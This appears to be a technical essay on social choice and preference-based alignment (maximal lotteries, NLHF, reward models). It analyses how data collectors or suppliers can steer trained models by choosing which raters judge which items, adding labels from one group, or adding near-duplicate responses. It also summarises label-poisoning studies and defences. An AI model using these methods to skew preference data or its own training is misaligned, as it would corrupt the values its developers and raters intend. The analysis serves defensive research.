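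Suppose Alice tends to be strict about health answers and Bob about political ones. If Alice was due to judge politics and Bob health, swapping their tasks makes "unsafe" verdicts more likely on both items, and the swap wouldn't show up in an audit that counts participation. The collector in the study does this on a larger scale, predicting each person's verdict on each new item from their past verdicts on similar ones, then picking the permitted assignment with the highest predicted total of "unsafe" verdicts. Because each person's workload is fixed, the collector can raise that total only by matching people to the topics on which they are strict.

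The first experiments use DICES, a dataset in which many people judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. Liu and colleagues simulated limited participation by revealing only the judgments that an assignment selected. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to predict the share of "unsafe" judgments, then compared it with models trained on six randomly drawn assignments.

| Design | Judgments per person | Change in share of new items flagged unsafe | 95% interval |
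|---|---|---|---|
| 104 people, first split | 3 | +63.1 points | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 104 people, second split | 3 | +5.0 points | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| 144 people, fewer items | 3 | +8.9 points | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 144 people, more items | 9 | +6.1 points | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first row shows a large change, but the other rows suggest that it is not typical. In the last design, the direction of the change is uncertain, because an earlier comparison with two random assignments gave a change of −5.5 points. Results also vary considerably between random assignments. In the first split, one produced a model that flagged nothing, and another produced a model that flagged about 31% of items.

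The collector's power depends on what it knows about individuals. In the first split, linking 100 past judgments to each person instead of 10 raised the share of flagged items by 49 percentage points, although the pooled history was the same.

A second set of experiments uses 48 people's ratings of hazards in short road videos, with three ratings per video. The collector could raise predicted hazard by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale or lower it by 3.5. The gap between the two resulting models disappeared when the researchers kept each person's record but shuffled which videos it referred to, so knowing who is generally strict was not enough to steer the result. Adjusting each model's average score with separate reference ratings removed most of the average shift, but some differences in flagged videos remained.

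In these experiments, people judged one item at a time, and the trained models give each item a single score. The experiments therefore do not test a pairwise preference model or a reward model trained on comparisons. Because the trained models have the same form as reward models, the results apply more naturally to reward-model training than to NLHF. The experiments were also simulations on recorded judgments, and the models scored existing items rather than writing responses.

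### Reversing a majority with honest answers

Liu and colleagues study pairwise comparisons only in the theoretical part of their work. For any set of three or more responses, they construct a pool of raters whose majorities would follow a single ranking if every rater judged every pair. By choosing which pairs each rater judges, a collector can produce any pattern of majorities from this pool, including cycles, while giving every rater the same number of pairs and every pair the same number of judgments.

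With three responses the pool has 27 raters. Seven rank them a, b, c, and four hold each of the other five rankings. In a full vote a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each by 15 to 12, so the maximal lottery picks a with certainty. Now let each rater judge one pair:

| Pair | Raters assigned to it | Collected result | Full vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | five a, b, c; four b, a, c | a wins 5 to 4 | a wins 15 to 12 |
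| a and c | four b, c, a; four c, b, a; one c, a, b | c wins 9 to 0 | a wins 15 to 12 |
| b and c | four a, c, b; three c, a, b; two a, b, c | c wins 7 to 2 | b wins 15 to 12 |

Every rater answers honestly and does the same amount of work, but c is now the Condorcet winner. The lottery therefore selects c, which loses every contest in the full vote, instead of the response that wins them all.

Large majorities are harder to reverse. If N raters could judge a pair and only k of them do, no choice of those k can reverse a majority that leads by N − k votes or more among all N. This protects the result when most raters judge most pairs, but gives little protection when data is sparse. With 1,000 raters and three labels per pair, the majority would have to lead by at least 997 votes. If two raters dissent, the lead is only 996, and a collector who can identify them can reverse the result by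 choosing them as two of the three raters.

A real collector has to guess who the dissenters are, which made steering much less effective in the two smaller designs of the DICES experiments. These designs allowed changes to a fifth of the 312 selected judgments. A selector who could see the answers in advance added 63 "unsafe" verdicts in each. A collector working from past judgments added nine in one design and lost three in the other.

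Liu and colleagues also compare reassignment with falsifying labels. They set 120 targets for the verdicts on DICES items and computed the fewest changes needed to reach each one. Honest reassignment could not reach 29 of them, usually because too few eligible people held the required view. In the 87 reachable cases that needed any change, reassignment took between one and two new assignments for every label that a falsifier would have to flip. They prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large in constructed cases, but on this data choosing the raters was nearly as efficient as changing their answers.

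### Volume from one group

A supplier who cannot choose all the raters may still be able to add comparisons from some of them. Munos and colleagues claim that a preference model's estimate does not depend on how often a pair comes up, but this is true only if the same mix of people judges the pair each time.

Suppose a tenth of raters belong to a group that prefers y to x 90% of the time, while the rest prefer x 60% of the time. The win rate of x in the whole population is then 55%, so a representative sample of 100 labels gives x about 55 votes. If the group supplies 13 more labels, less than 12% of the new total, x's expected share drops to 49.8% and y becomes the majority winner, even though every rater answered honestly.

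A neural preference model spreads such a shift to other pairs because it estimates win rates from the text of the responses, so similar responses get similar estimates. In an extreme case, the model cannot distinguish x from a variant x′ when either is compared with y. If x has ten labels with 60% in its favour and x′ has 90 labels with 30% in its favour, the best single estimate for both is 33%. The model then predicts that x loses to y, even though most of the labels for x favour it. A developer can't remove this pooling without losing a benefit, since it also keeps one odd answer from distorting the estimate for a pair with few labels.

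Copying a response adds a row and a column to the table of margins, whereas copying a comparison only adds weight to an existing entry. In the running example, entering every comparison of b with c twice doubles b's margin from three votes to six. This raises the probability of response a from 60% to 75% in a lottery computed from raw margins. A lottery computed from win rates doesn't change, because b's win rate against c is still 80%. But if a supplier copies only the four votes for b over c, that win rate rises to eight ninths, which raises the probability of response a to 66% in the lottery computed from win rates.

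Removing duplicate rows can also distort the result. If five raters judge the same two texts and split four to one, a filter that ignores who gave each verdict would keep one row per verdict and turn the vote into a tie. To remove repeats safely, a developer needs to know which rater produced each row.

### What corrupted labels do to a trained model

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the effect of wrong preference labels. They cover altered answers rather than the choice of which comparisons are made, but they give a rough idea of how much a given share of bad data can change a model.

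Randomly corrupting labels seems to do limited damage at first. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, after swapping the labels on up to half of the pairs. The average score difference between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were swapped for one with two billion. A model trained on pure noise ranked responses by length instead of becoming neutral, so a model's existing tendencies can shape its rankings when the labels are bad.

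Targeted corruption can have a larger effect while altering fewer comparisons. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of direct preference optimisation in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured responses with an unrequested negative opinion of AI. Both models showed more of this behaviour on new prompts, while their scores on the ordinary benchmark still improved. The effect was weaker on the models' written answers than on their preferences between given responses. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which RLHF was vulnerable to flipped labels and existing defences helped only a little.

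No published study appears to have corrupted the labels behind a pairwise preference model or a Nash-trained language model and measured the result. The nearest theoretical work is *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns games among several agents whose rewards follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the data cover all relevant behaviour evenly, its algorithm finds a policy whose distance from equilibrium grows roughly in proportion to the share of corrupted data. However, someone manipulating the choice of comparisons would try to prevent even coverage.

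*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* comes closest to studying this in practice, because it tests Nash training when the true preferences differ from the estimated ones. The paper simulates cycles among three responses with one slim majority and two solid ones. Suppose 53% of raters prefer a to b, 80% prefer b to c, and 80% prefer c to a. The maximal lottery gives a and b about 48% each and c about 5%. If replacing a few raters lowers the 53% to below half, b beats both rivals and gets all the probability.

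The proposed remedy is to train for the worst case within a chosen range of possible win rates. In the simulated games, this closed between 91% and 97% of the gap between ordinary Nash training and the best achievable worst case, provided the range was the right size. When the range allowed for much larger errors than occurred, the result was worse than with ordinary training. Another test changed the weights of three simulated groups of annotators, which is similar to the effect of an unbalanced pool of raters. The policy trained for the worst case beat the ordinary one under at least 77% of the reweightings. On a summarisation task with AI judges whose preferences were not used in training, it won five of six comparisons, with 58% to 73% of the verdicts, and tied the sixth.

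### Random assignment, balance and limits

The most direct defence is to stop anyone with an interest in the outcome from choosing the pairs. Liu and colleagues tested a partial version on the road videos, fixing half of the assignments by a rule that ignored people's views and letting the collector choose the rest, without changing anyone's workload. The gap between the models steered upwards and downwards fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and with another type of model from 9.0 to 3.5. Fixing all the assignments this way would leave the collector with no choice, but the large differences between random assignments on DICES show that chance can still skew a model when each item has only three judgments. More labels per pair would reduce that problem.

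Random assignment doesn't stop a rater from skipping a pair. Counting a skipped pair as half a vote for each side doesn't help either, because in the running example it gives the same 50%, 25%, 25% as the raw margins. If raters are asked to judge every pair for a prompt, a developer could discard all of a rater's answers on that prompt whenever one is missing. Skipping one pair would then amount to abstaining, and the participation theorem would apply. This would also discard the answers of people who skipped a pair for good reasons, and it wouldn't stop a rater from lying.

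A developer can correct for an over-represented group by estimating the win rate within each group and weighting the results by population share. In the example with 13 extra labels, this restores the 55%. The correction works only if the groups capture the disagreement that matters. The DICES designs fixed the gender mix of the people judging each item, and in the larger dataset the mix of gender and locale, yet the collector could still steer the model. Balancing topics as well, so that each person judges a set number of items of each kind, narrowed the gap on the road videos to 5.0 points, from 6.5 with an arbitrary grouping. It brought no clear improvement on the conversations.

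Limiting the share of labels each source can supply works even when nobody knows which groups disagree. If a source supplies a share s of the labels on a pair and always votes against x, it can lower x's honest win rate P to no less than (1 − s) × P. A 55% majority therefore remains a majority if no source supplies more than about 9% of the labels, and a 60% majority does if none supplies more than about 16%. The limit has to apply to each pair, or at least to each narrow topic, and not just to the whole dataset. It also has to count a person with several accounts as one source.

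## Why exact duplicates do not change a maximal lottery

Capping how many labels each source supplies does not limit how many responses a source can add. Someone who adds ten versions of one answer changes no existing votes, but the ten versions might together get more probability than the original had alone. Exact clones cannot do this under a maximal lottery. The proof is short and also shows the limits of this protection.

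### What independence of clones requires

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, begins with his run for class treasurer at the age of twelve. He ran against Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

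Adding a similar candidate hurt the original in that election, but under the Borda rule it can help. If every voter ranks a copy immediately below the original, the original gets an extra point from every voter, while a rival gets one only from voters who rank it above both. So anyone who wants to exploit duplicates has to know which rule is in use.

Tideman calls a rule independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot does not affect whether a member of the clone set wins or whether any particular candidate outside the set wins. His ranked pairs rule has this property in almost all cases and is also Condorcet-consistent. It accepts pairwise majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) adds a tie-breaking method that covers the remaining cases.

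The minimax rule, which picks the response whose worst result is best, resists clones only when they come in pairs. Suppose 55% of raters prefer x to y, so minimax picks x. Now replace x with three wordings that form a cycle, in which two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. Each wording's lowest win rate is now one third, while y's is still 45%, so minimax picks y. The method of Kim and colleagues approaches minimax at high values of β, so it has the same weakness there. A maximal lottery gives each of the three wordings a probability of 1/3 and y none.

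### Dividing probability among the clones

When a rule returns a lottery, independence of clones means that adding clones of a response does not change the probability of any response outside the clone set. The clones' total probability therefore equals the probability one of them would get without the others. The condition does not restrict how the clones split this total, so a rule could satisfy it and still give all of it to the wording that raters like least.

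Laffond, Lainé and Laslier (1996), in *Composition-consistent tournament solutions and social choice functions*, introduced the stronger requirement of composition-consistency. For lotteries, it fixes the division as well:

probability of a clone = probability of the set × probability of that clone in a vote among the clones alone.

Brandl and Brandt illustrate the calculation with three responses, a, b and b′, an example Brandl and colleagues had also used. A third of the voters rank them a, b′, b; a sixth rank them a, b, b′; and half rank them b, b′, a. Nobody places a between b and b′, so those two are clones. Suppose a rule gives a and b probability 1/2 each when b′ is absent, and gives b 2/3 and b′ 1/3 when a is absent. Composition-consistency then requires probabilities of 1/2 for a, 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for b, and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for b′.

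Random dictatorship gives exactly those lotteries on the two shorter lists. On the full list, it gives a and b probability 1/2 each and b′ probability 0, because nobody ranks b′ first. Since a's probability does not change, random dictatorship satisfies the weaker condition, but it fails composition-consistency.

The maximal lottery satisfies composition-consistency in an example with different numbers, where two thirds of the voters prefer b to its clone b′. Because b wins the vote between the clones, b′ gets zero probability. Since a and b tie, any split of the probability between a and b is maximal, including half and half.

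No rule that always splits probability between two responses in proportion to their votes can be composition-consistent. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses a, b, c and 40% rank them c, b, a. Nobody places a between b and c, so b and c are clones and a should get 60%. Nobody places c between a and b, so a and b are also clones. Together they should get 60%, and a should get 60% of that, or 36%, which contradicts the first result. Brandl and colleagues prove more generally that if a composition-consistent rule returns a mix that gives two responses some probability each, it must also allow every other mix of them for the same votes, as a maximal lottery does when there is a tie. A developer who wants the model to answer in proportion to its raters' views therefore has to give up composition-consistency.

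### The proof for maximal lotteries

Let one clone, b, represent the set. Let p be a maximal lottery over the outside responses and b, and let q be a maximal lottery over the clones alone. In the combined lottery, each outside response x keeps its probability p(x), and each clone y gets p(b) × q(y). This lottery is maximal if it at least breaks even against each individual response.

- **Against an outside response z:** All the clones have the same margin over z as b does. Together they have probability p(b), so they contribute exactly what b contributed before. The expected margin is the one p has against z, which is at least zero.
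- **Against a clone k:** Each outside response has the same margin over k as over b. Since p at least breaks even against b, and b has a margin of zero against itself, the outside responses contribute at least zero. The clones contribute p(b) times the expected margin of q against k, which is also at least zero.

Brandl and colleagues also prove the converse, that every maximal lottery over the full list has this form. When the number of raters is odd and all rankings are strict, there is only one maximal lottery, so it must be the combined one.

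In the running example, a has probability 60%, and b and c have 20% each. Suppose three clones, b₁, b₂ and b₃, replace b, and the raters disagree about them in the same pattern as about a, b and c. Then b₁ beats b₂ by one vote, b₂ beats b₃ by three, and b₃ beats b₁ by one. A maximal lottery over the clones alone gives them 60%, 20% and 20%, so they divide b's original 20% into 12%, 4% and 4%. Responses a and c keep their 60% and 20%.

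With two clones and an odd number of raters, the wording that the majority prefers gets the whole 20%, and a model that matched the target exactly would never produce the other one. Adding a worse copy of a response therefore doesn't change the lottery. If the copy is better, the old wording's probability moves to it, and all other responses keep theirs.

The proof uses only margins, so it covers not just exact clones but any two responses that have the same margin against each of the others, even if raters don't rank them next to each other. In an extreme case, half the raters rank three responses b, c, b′ and the other half rank them b′, c, b. Every rater places c between b and b′, but both tie with c, so the proof applies. This helps developers who train on win rates and never see complete rankings. The same argument works for the majorities-only lottery, because equal margins also mean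 equal wins.

### The only rule with both kinds of consistency

Random dictatorship and ranked pairs are also independent of clones, so that property alone does not single out the maximal lottery. To single it out, Brandl and colleagues combine composition-consistency with population-consistency, which requires that if a rule returns the same lottery for two separate groups of raters, it also returns that lottery when the groups merge. A developer might want this when two contractors collect data separately. If both datasets lead to the same target, pooling them should not change it, and nobody should be able to change the result by choosing how to divide the raters into batches.

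Brandl and colleagues proved in 2016 that the maximal lottery is the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both conditions. They described raters only by the share who hold each ranking. In 2026, Brandl and Brandt extended the theorem to the standard setting with a finite number of individual voters and weakened one of its technical assumptions. They also proved a version that replaces composition-consistency with independence of clones and a weak form of Condorcet-consistency.

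Borda and other rules that award points for positions in a ranking satisfy population-consistency but not composition-consistency. The majorities-only lottery violates population-consistency, as an example with two groups of five raters shows. The first group is the running example, where a beats b by one vote, b beats c by three and c beats a by one. In the second group, two raters rank the responses c, b, a, two rank them b, a, c, and one ranks them a, c, b. The cycle now runs the other way: b beats a by three votes, a beats c by one and c beats b by one. The majorities-only lottery gives each response 1/3 in both groups. But when the groups merge, b beats both a and c by two votes, so the lottery gives b all the probability.

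The ordinary maximal lottery also picks b in the merged group, but that does not violate population-consistency, because the lotteries for the separate groups differ. The first group's lottery gives 60% to a, and the second group's gives 60% to c.

The table combines findings by Tideman, by Brandl and colleagues, and by Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023). *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, the 2023 paper, compares voting rules as ways of ranking AI systems.

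| Rule | Population-consistent | Independent of clones | Condorcet-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | yes | no | no |
| Random dictatorship | yes | yes | no |
| Copeland | no | no | yes |
| Ranked pairs | no | yes | yes |
| Majorities-only lottery | no | yes | yes |
| Maximal lottery | yes | yes | yes |

A rule must use some randomness to be both population-consistent and independent of clones. Brandl and Brandt prove that no rule that only names a set of winners, without assigning probabilities, can have both properties.

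The theorem assumes, for example, that copying the whole pool of raters never changes the outcome and that adding a suitable rater can always settle a tie between lotteries. It also assumes that there are infinitely many possible responses. When the number is finite but at least five, Brandl and Brandt describe other rules that satisfy both conditions, although any lottery such a rule returns is still approximately maximal. The number of texts up to a given length is finite but enormous, so this exception probably matters little for language models.

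The more a developer cares about population-consistency, the more reason the theorem gives them to use the maximal lottery. A developer concerned only with duplicates could use random dictatorship if they could collect raters' favourites, or ranked pairs if they needed a deterministic answer.

### An experiment with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether training preserves this property in a small language model. They used Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, in the version not trained to follow instructions. They prompted the model to name its favourite colour from a short list. For each experiment, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colours and a simulated rater and recording which colour the rater preferred.

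One copy of the model was trained with standard RLHF using PPO, and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a relative of NLHF. In SPO, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others. Neither method included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Simulated raters | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | blue | blue |
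| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | red | blue |
| One each: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | green | about 1/3 each |

Where the table lists one colour, the trained model chose it with probability close to one. In the last row, RLHF's choice of green was arbitrary because all three colours tie under the Borda rule.

Green comes directly after red in every ranking, so red and green are exact clones. The first two rows are therefore in effect a clone test, though Maura-Rivero and colleagues present them as a test of whether an irrelevant alternative changes the outcome. The result reproduces the effect that Tideman described for the Borda rule. With two colours, blue leads red by three points to two. Adding green gives red an extra point from all five raters but gives blue one from only three, so the scores become 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for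 green.

Overturning a larger majority takes more clones. If a share s of raters prefer blue to red, and everyone ranks k clones directly below red, red has the higher Borda score when k is greater than (2s − 1)/(1 − s). One clone is enough to overturn a 60% majority, and nine are enough for a 90% majority. This works only if the clones are worse than the original. If raters preferred red to each copy only half the time, red's average win rate would stay below 50%, and blue would keep its lead regardless of the number of copies.

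Lanctot and colleagues give a similar example for Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the same kind of formula as a reward model. System A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. Most of the comparisons involve copies of B, so the ratings fit those results more closely than the direct results between A and C.

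The colour experiment supports the theory, but it is an easy test. Blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green, so any Condorcet-consistent method should choose it both times, even one based on the Copeland rule, which is not independent of clones. A harder test, which none of the three experiments includes, would add a clone of one colour to the cycle in the last row and check that each of the other two colours stays at about a third.

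The set-up also removes most of the difficulties of real training. There are only three answers, each a single colour word, and each pair gets about 680 comparisons, so a 60% majority is almost certain to show up in the data. SPO took its win rates directly from the dataset instead of from a learned preference model. A tenth of each SPO training batch consisted of the three colour words in equal proportions, so every colour kept appearing in training. The raters were simulated, ranked the clones consistently and never misreported their preferences.

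### Adding a response that is not a clone

Independence of clones does not protect the lottery from other new responses, nor should it. If a supplier adds a response that beats every existing one, a majority rule ought to choose it. It is less welcome that the lottery can also change when a new response beats the current winner but loses to something else. Suppose x beats y by 20 votes, so the lottery chooses x with certainty. Someone then adds z, which beats x by 10 votes but loses to y by 40. The three responses now form a cycle, and the lottery gives x 57%, y 14% and z 29%. The probability of y has risen from 0 to 14%, although no rater has changed their mind about x and y.

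Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense, meaning that the collective preference between two lotteries depends only on people's preferences among the responses in them. Adding z therefore does not change how x compares with y, but it can change which lottery is best overall.

By the definition of a maximal lottery, the old lottery remains maximal after a new response is added if it at least ties with that response on average. Otherwise, it has to change. Suppose a response d joins the running example, where a has 60% and b and c have 20% each. If d beats b and c but loses to a, each by one vote, the old lottery beats d by 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 votes on average. The old lottery therefore remains maximal, and d gets zero probability.

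If d instead beats a but loses to b and c, again by one vote each, the old lottery loses to d by 0.2 votes on average. The new maximal lottery gives a, b and d a probability of 1/3 each and c a probability of 0. A supplier who wanted the model to give response b more often could therefore add d.

The five raters can produce these margins with the following rankings:

- d, a, b, c
- a, d, b, c
- b, c, d, a (two raters)
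- c, a, b, d

Four of the five raters rank d right next to a, and the last ranks b between them. If that rater had ranked d directly below a, then a and d would have been exact clones, and b and c would have kept their 20% each.

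## When near-duplicates do change the result

In the last example, one rater in five placed b between a and its near-copy d, and the probability of every response changed. That is a large share of the raters, but in a close contest, three in ten thousand are enough for a near-duplicate to shift a quarter of the probability to a rival from an answer that had all of it.

### Why exact clones are rare

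Suppose each rater independently has a 1% chance of ranking some other response between two given paraphrases. The pair then has a 37% chance of being exact clones with 100 raters, and a 0.004% chance with 1,000. The theorem on exact clones requires only that the two paraphrases have equal margins against every other response, so raters who separate them in opposite orders can cancel out, but only if they do so exactly for each of those responses.

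Raters react to wording as well as content, and so do the reward models used in their place. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to paraphrase prompts and pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, then checked whether reward models still preferred the better one. The accuracy of a reward model with standard training fell by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat and by 11.8 on safety questions, so its preference changed on at least that share of pairs. Because the paraphrasing changed both responses at once, these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of rewording one response.

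Near-duplicates are common. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and scored their similarity with a text-embedding model. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a baseline, because any two answers to the same prompt have a lot in common. When they re-examined responses to a request for a metaphor about time, they found one dominant image and many rarer ones. One dominant image is enough to create the voting problem, because it means that many responses are variants of the same answer.

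Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of a set of response pairs, and the votes were often close. Whether near-duplicates change the result depends as much on how close the vote is as on how similar the responses are.

### Two ways to measure closeness

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how far two candidates are from being exact clones in two ways:

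- **Deletion distance, α.** The share of voters one would have to remove for the two to become exact clones, which is the share who rank something between them.
- **Swap distance, β.** The average number of swaps between neighbouring candidates that each voter's ranking would need to bring the two together.

Deletion distance and swap distance are always equal with three candidates, but they can differ widely with more. In one of Delemazure's examples, ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine voters place two candidates side by side, while the tenth places one of them first and the other last. The deletion distance is 0.1, but the swap distance is 9.8 because it takes 98 swaps to make the two candidates adjacent in the tenth ranking.

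Both measures suit short lists better than long ones. Over all pairs of m candidates, α always averages (m − 2)/m, which is 0.5 for four candidates and 0.98 for a hundred. If a list contains ten paraphrases of one answer, most raters will rank some of them between any given two, so each pair may look far apart even though the ten together form a perfect set of clones. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (2025) studies three types of imperfect clones and finds that identifying them is computationally intractable in most versions of the problem. It also suggests that realistic clones would combine two defects, with only some voters recognising them and even those voters doing so only approximately. Paraphrases probably have both defects.

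### No majority rule passes the strict test

Delemazure's strict test extends Tideman's condition to near-clones. Removing either of two near-clones must not change whether any candidate outside the pair wins, and if either near-clone won before the removal, the remaining one must win afterward. Any rule that follows the majority when there are only two candidates fails this test at every distance above zero.

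The proof needs one profile. Suppose 1,001 raters rank three responses:

- 500 rank them x, y, z
- 500 rank them z, y, x
- one ranks them x, z, y

No rater places x between y and z, so y and z are exact clones. Response x beats each of them by 501 to 500, and z beats y by the same score.

The rule fails whichever response it picks. If it picks x, then its near-clone y should win once x is removed, but z beats y. If it picks y or z, then the winner's exact clone should win once the winner is removed, but x beats that clone. A larger pool can make the single rater's share arbitrarily small, so the rule can fail at any positive distance between near-clones.

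Delemazure concedes that the test may be too strict, since a voter who separates two near-clones might rank one first and the other last. A majority rule is hard to fault for choosing x here, because x beats every other alternative.

The theorem is about rules that return a set of winners, so it doesn't apply directly to lotteries. But it covers the maximal lottery if every response that can get positive probability counts as a winner, because with only two responses the maximal lottery is majority rule, as Brandl and colleagues note. The theorem doesn't show how much probability moves, but the profile does. With only y and z on the list, z gets probability 1. Adding x, which all but one of the 1,001 raters rank next to y, reduces z's probability to 0.

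For randomised rules, Delemazure proposes a softer requirement as future work, where removing a near-clone may change a candidate's probability only by an amount that depends on α or β. The maximal lottery cannot meet any useful version of this, because z loses all its probability in this profile however small α is. Random dictatorship can meet it, because when x disappears, an outside response gains only from raters who ranked x first and that response second. Those raters separate x from y, so the gain is at most α.

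### A weaker test, and what real rankings show

A weaker test requires only that removing at least one of the two near-clones leaves the result unchanged. A rule fails it if each near-clone would win without the other but both lose when they run together. Delemazure examines three rules that handle exact clones correctly: ranked pairs, Schulze's rule (which compares chains of majorities) and instant-runoff voting (which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places). With four or more candidates, all three fail even the weaker test at every positive distance.

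When there are three candidates and the rule produces a single winner, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule pass at any distance, and instant-runoff voting passes up to α = 1/3. With any number of candidates, Condorcet-consistent rules pass whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because at least one of the two near-clones then loses, and removing it doesn't change the winner.

Delemazure then tested ranked pairs, instant-runoff voting, Borda and plurality (the option ranked first most often wins) on three collections of real rankings. The last four rows give the share of near-clone pairs (0 < α ≤ 0.2) that pass the strict test.

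| | Scottish local elections | Mini-juries | Figure skating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | 1,070 | 2,581 | 48 |
| Voters in each | 43 to 2,905 | 5 | 7 to 9 |
| Candidates in each | 3 to 14 | 4 | 14 to 30 |
| Contests with exact clones | none | 36.5% | 46% |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 83% | 100% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 94% | 85% | 100% |
| Borda | 84% | 71% | 100% |
| Plurality | 84% | 73% | 100% |

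The Scottish elections had no exact clones, although parties often ran several candidates. On average, 24% of voters ranked another candidate between even the closest pair in a contest. When a pair's α was at most 0.2, both candidates belonged to the same party 99.4% of the time. Figure skating contests usually had a clear winner, so removing another skater rarely changed the result.

Of the datasets here, the mini-juries most resemble preference data for a language model. In each, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions on topics such as climate change. Random rankings of that size contain exact clones 17.3% of the time, about half as often as the real ones. With five voters, an α of 0.2 means that exactly one person ranked another statement between the pair. Ranked pairs fails the strict test for 17% of these near-clones, compared with 38%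 of all pairs and none of the exact clones. It passes the weaker test for 96% of the near-clones.

So closeness helps in practice, though the theorems don't guarantee it. But none of the four rules is a lottery, and a lottery can fail where ranked pairs passes.

### A close contest between two answers

Suppose b beats a with 52% of the votes, so the maximal lottery picks b with certainty. Someone adds b′, a near-copy of b. Slightly more raters prefer b′ to b, 51%, but b′ gets only 49% against a. These rankings by 100 raters produce exactly those figures:

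| Ranking | Raters |
|---|---|
| b, b′, a | 23 |
| b′, b, a | 26 |
| a, b, b′ | 23 |
| a, b′, b | 25 |
| b, a, b′ | 3 |

Only the last three raters separate b from b′. But now b beats a by four votes, a beats b′ by two, and b′ beats b by two, which is a cycle. By the rule for three-way cycles, a and b each get probability 1/4 and b′ gets 1/2. The combined probability of b and its near-copy b′ therefore falls from 1 to 3/4.

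Shrinking all the margins by the same factor leaves the lottery unchanged. With 10,000 raters, b could beat a by 5,002 to 4,998, a could beat b′ by 5,001 to 4,999, and b′ could beat b by 5,001 to 4,999. The margins are again four, two and two votes, and a still gets 1/4, although only three of the 10,000 raters need to rank a between b and b′. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that an approximate clone can change a maximal lottery however close the approximation is.

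The family can lose far more than a quarter. Suppose b beats a with 51%, b′ gets 49% against a, and 70% of raters prefer b′ to b. Only two raters in 100 need to prefer b to a but a to b′ for the copies to differ like this. The margin between b and b′ is twenty times each of the others, so a gets 91% and the two copies get 4.5% each. Only b beats a, and b loses heavily to b′, so a gains as more raters prefer b′ to b. A supplier who wants the model to give answer a could therefore look for a version of b that most people prefer to the original but that narrowly loses to a.

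Merging the copies doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on which copy is kept. If a filter removes b′, b gets all the probability again, but if it removes b, a gets all of it by beating b′ 51 to 49. Removing either copy changes the lottery, so the maximal lottery fails even Delemazure's weaker test with only three responses. His positive result for three candidates doesn't cover this case because it assumes a single winner. In the 52% example, ranked pairs would choose b or b′ because it accepts the largest majority, b over a, before the other two.

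### When the family keeps everything

Now suppose b beats a with 60% and b′ beats a with 57%. The copies differ by three points against a, as in the 52% example, but here both beat it. Whichever copy beats the other is the Condorcet winner, and a still gets no probability.

This also holds for larger families. If every member beats every outside response, the maximal lottery gives probability only to family members. Suppose a lottery gave some probability to outsiders. If it gave them all the probability, any family member would beat it. Otherwise, compare it with a lottery over only its family members, in their original proportions. The family part ties with this second lottery on average, and the outside part loses to it, so the first lottery is beaten and cannot be maximal. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, state the general result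 that NLHF gives probability only to the Smith set, provided there are no ties. Any family whose members all beat every outsider contains that set.

Adding a near-duplicate b′ does no harm, even in a close contest, if b′ does no better than the original b against any opponent, including b itself. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, prove for a broader class of lotteries that adding such versions doesn't change the probability of any response other than b and its versions. This holds for an ordinary maximal lottery because if b cannot beat the lottery on average, a version that does no better cannot beat it either. To do damage, b′ has to be better than b in one comparison and worse in another.

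The exact requirement follows from the definition of a maximal lottery. With no ties, the family keeps all the probability if the maximal lottery over its members alone at least ties with every outsider on average, and otherwise it loses some. In the 52% example, that inner lottery always picks b′, which loses to a. Adding a third wording could let the family keep all the probability. If three wordings beat one another in a circle by equal margins and get 52%, 52% and 49% against a, the inner lottery gives each of them 1/3 and beats a with an average of 51%.

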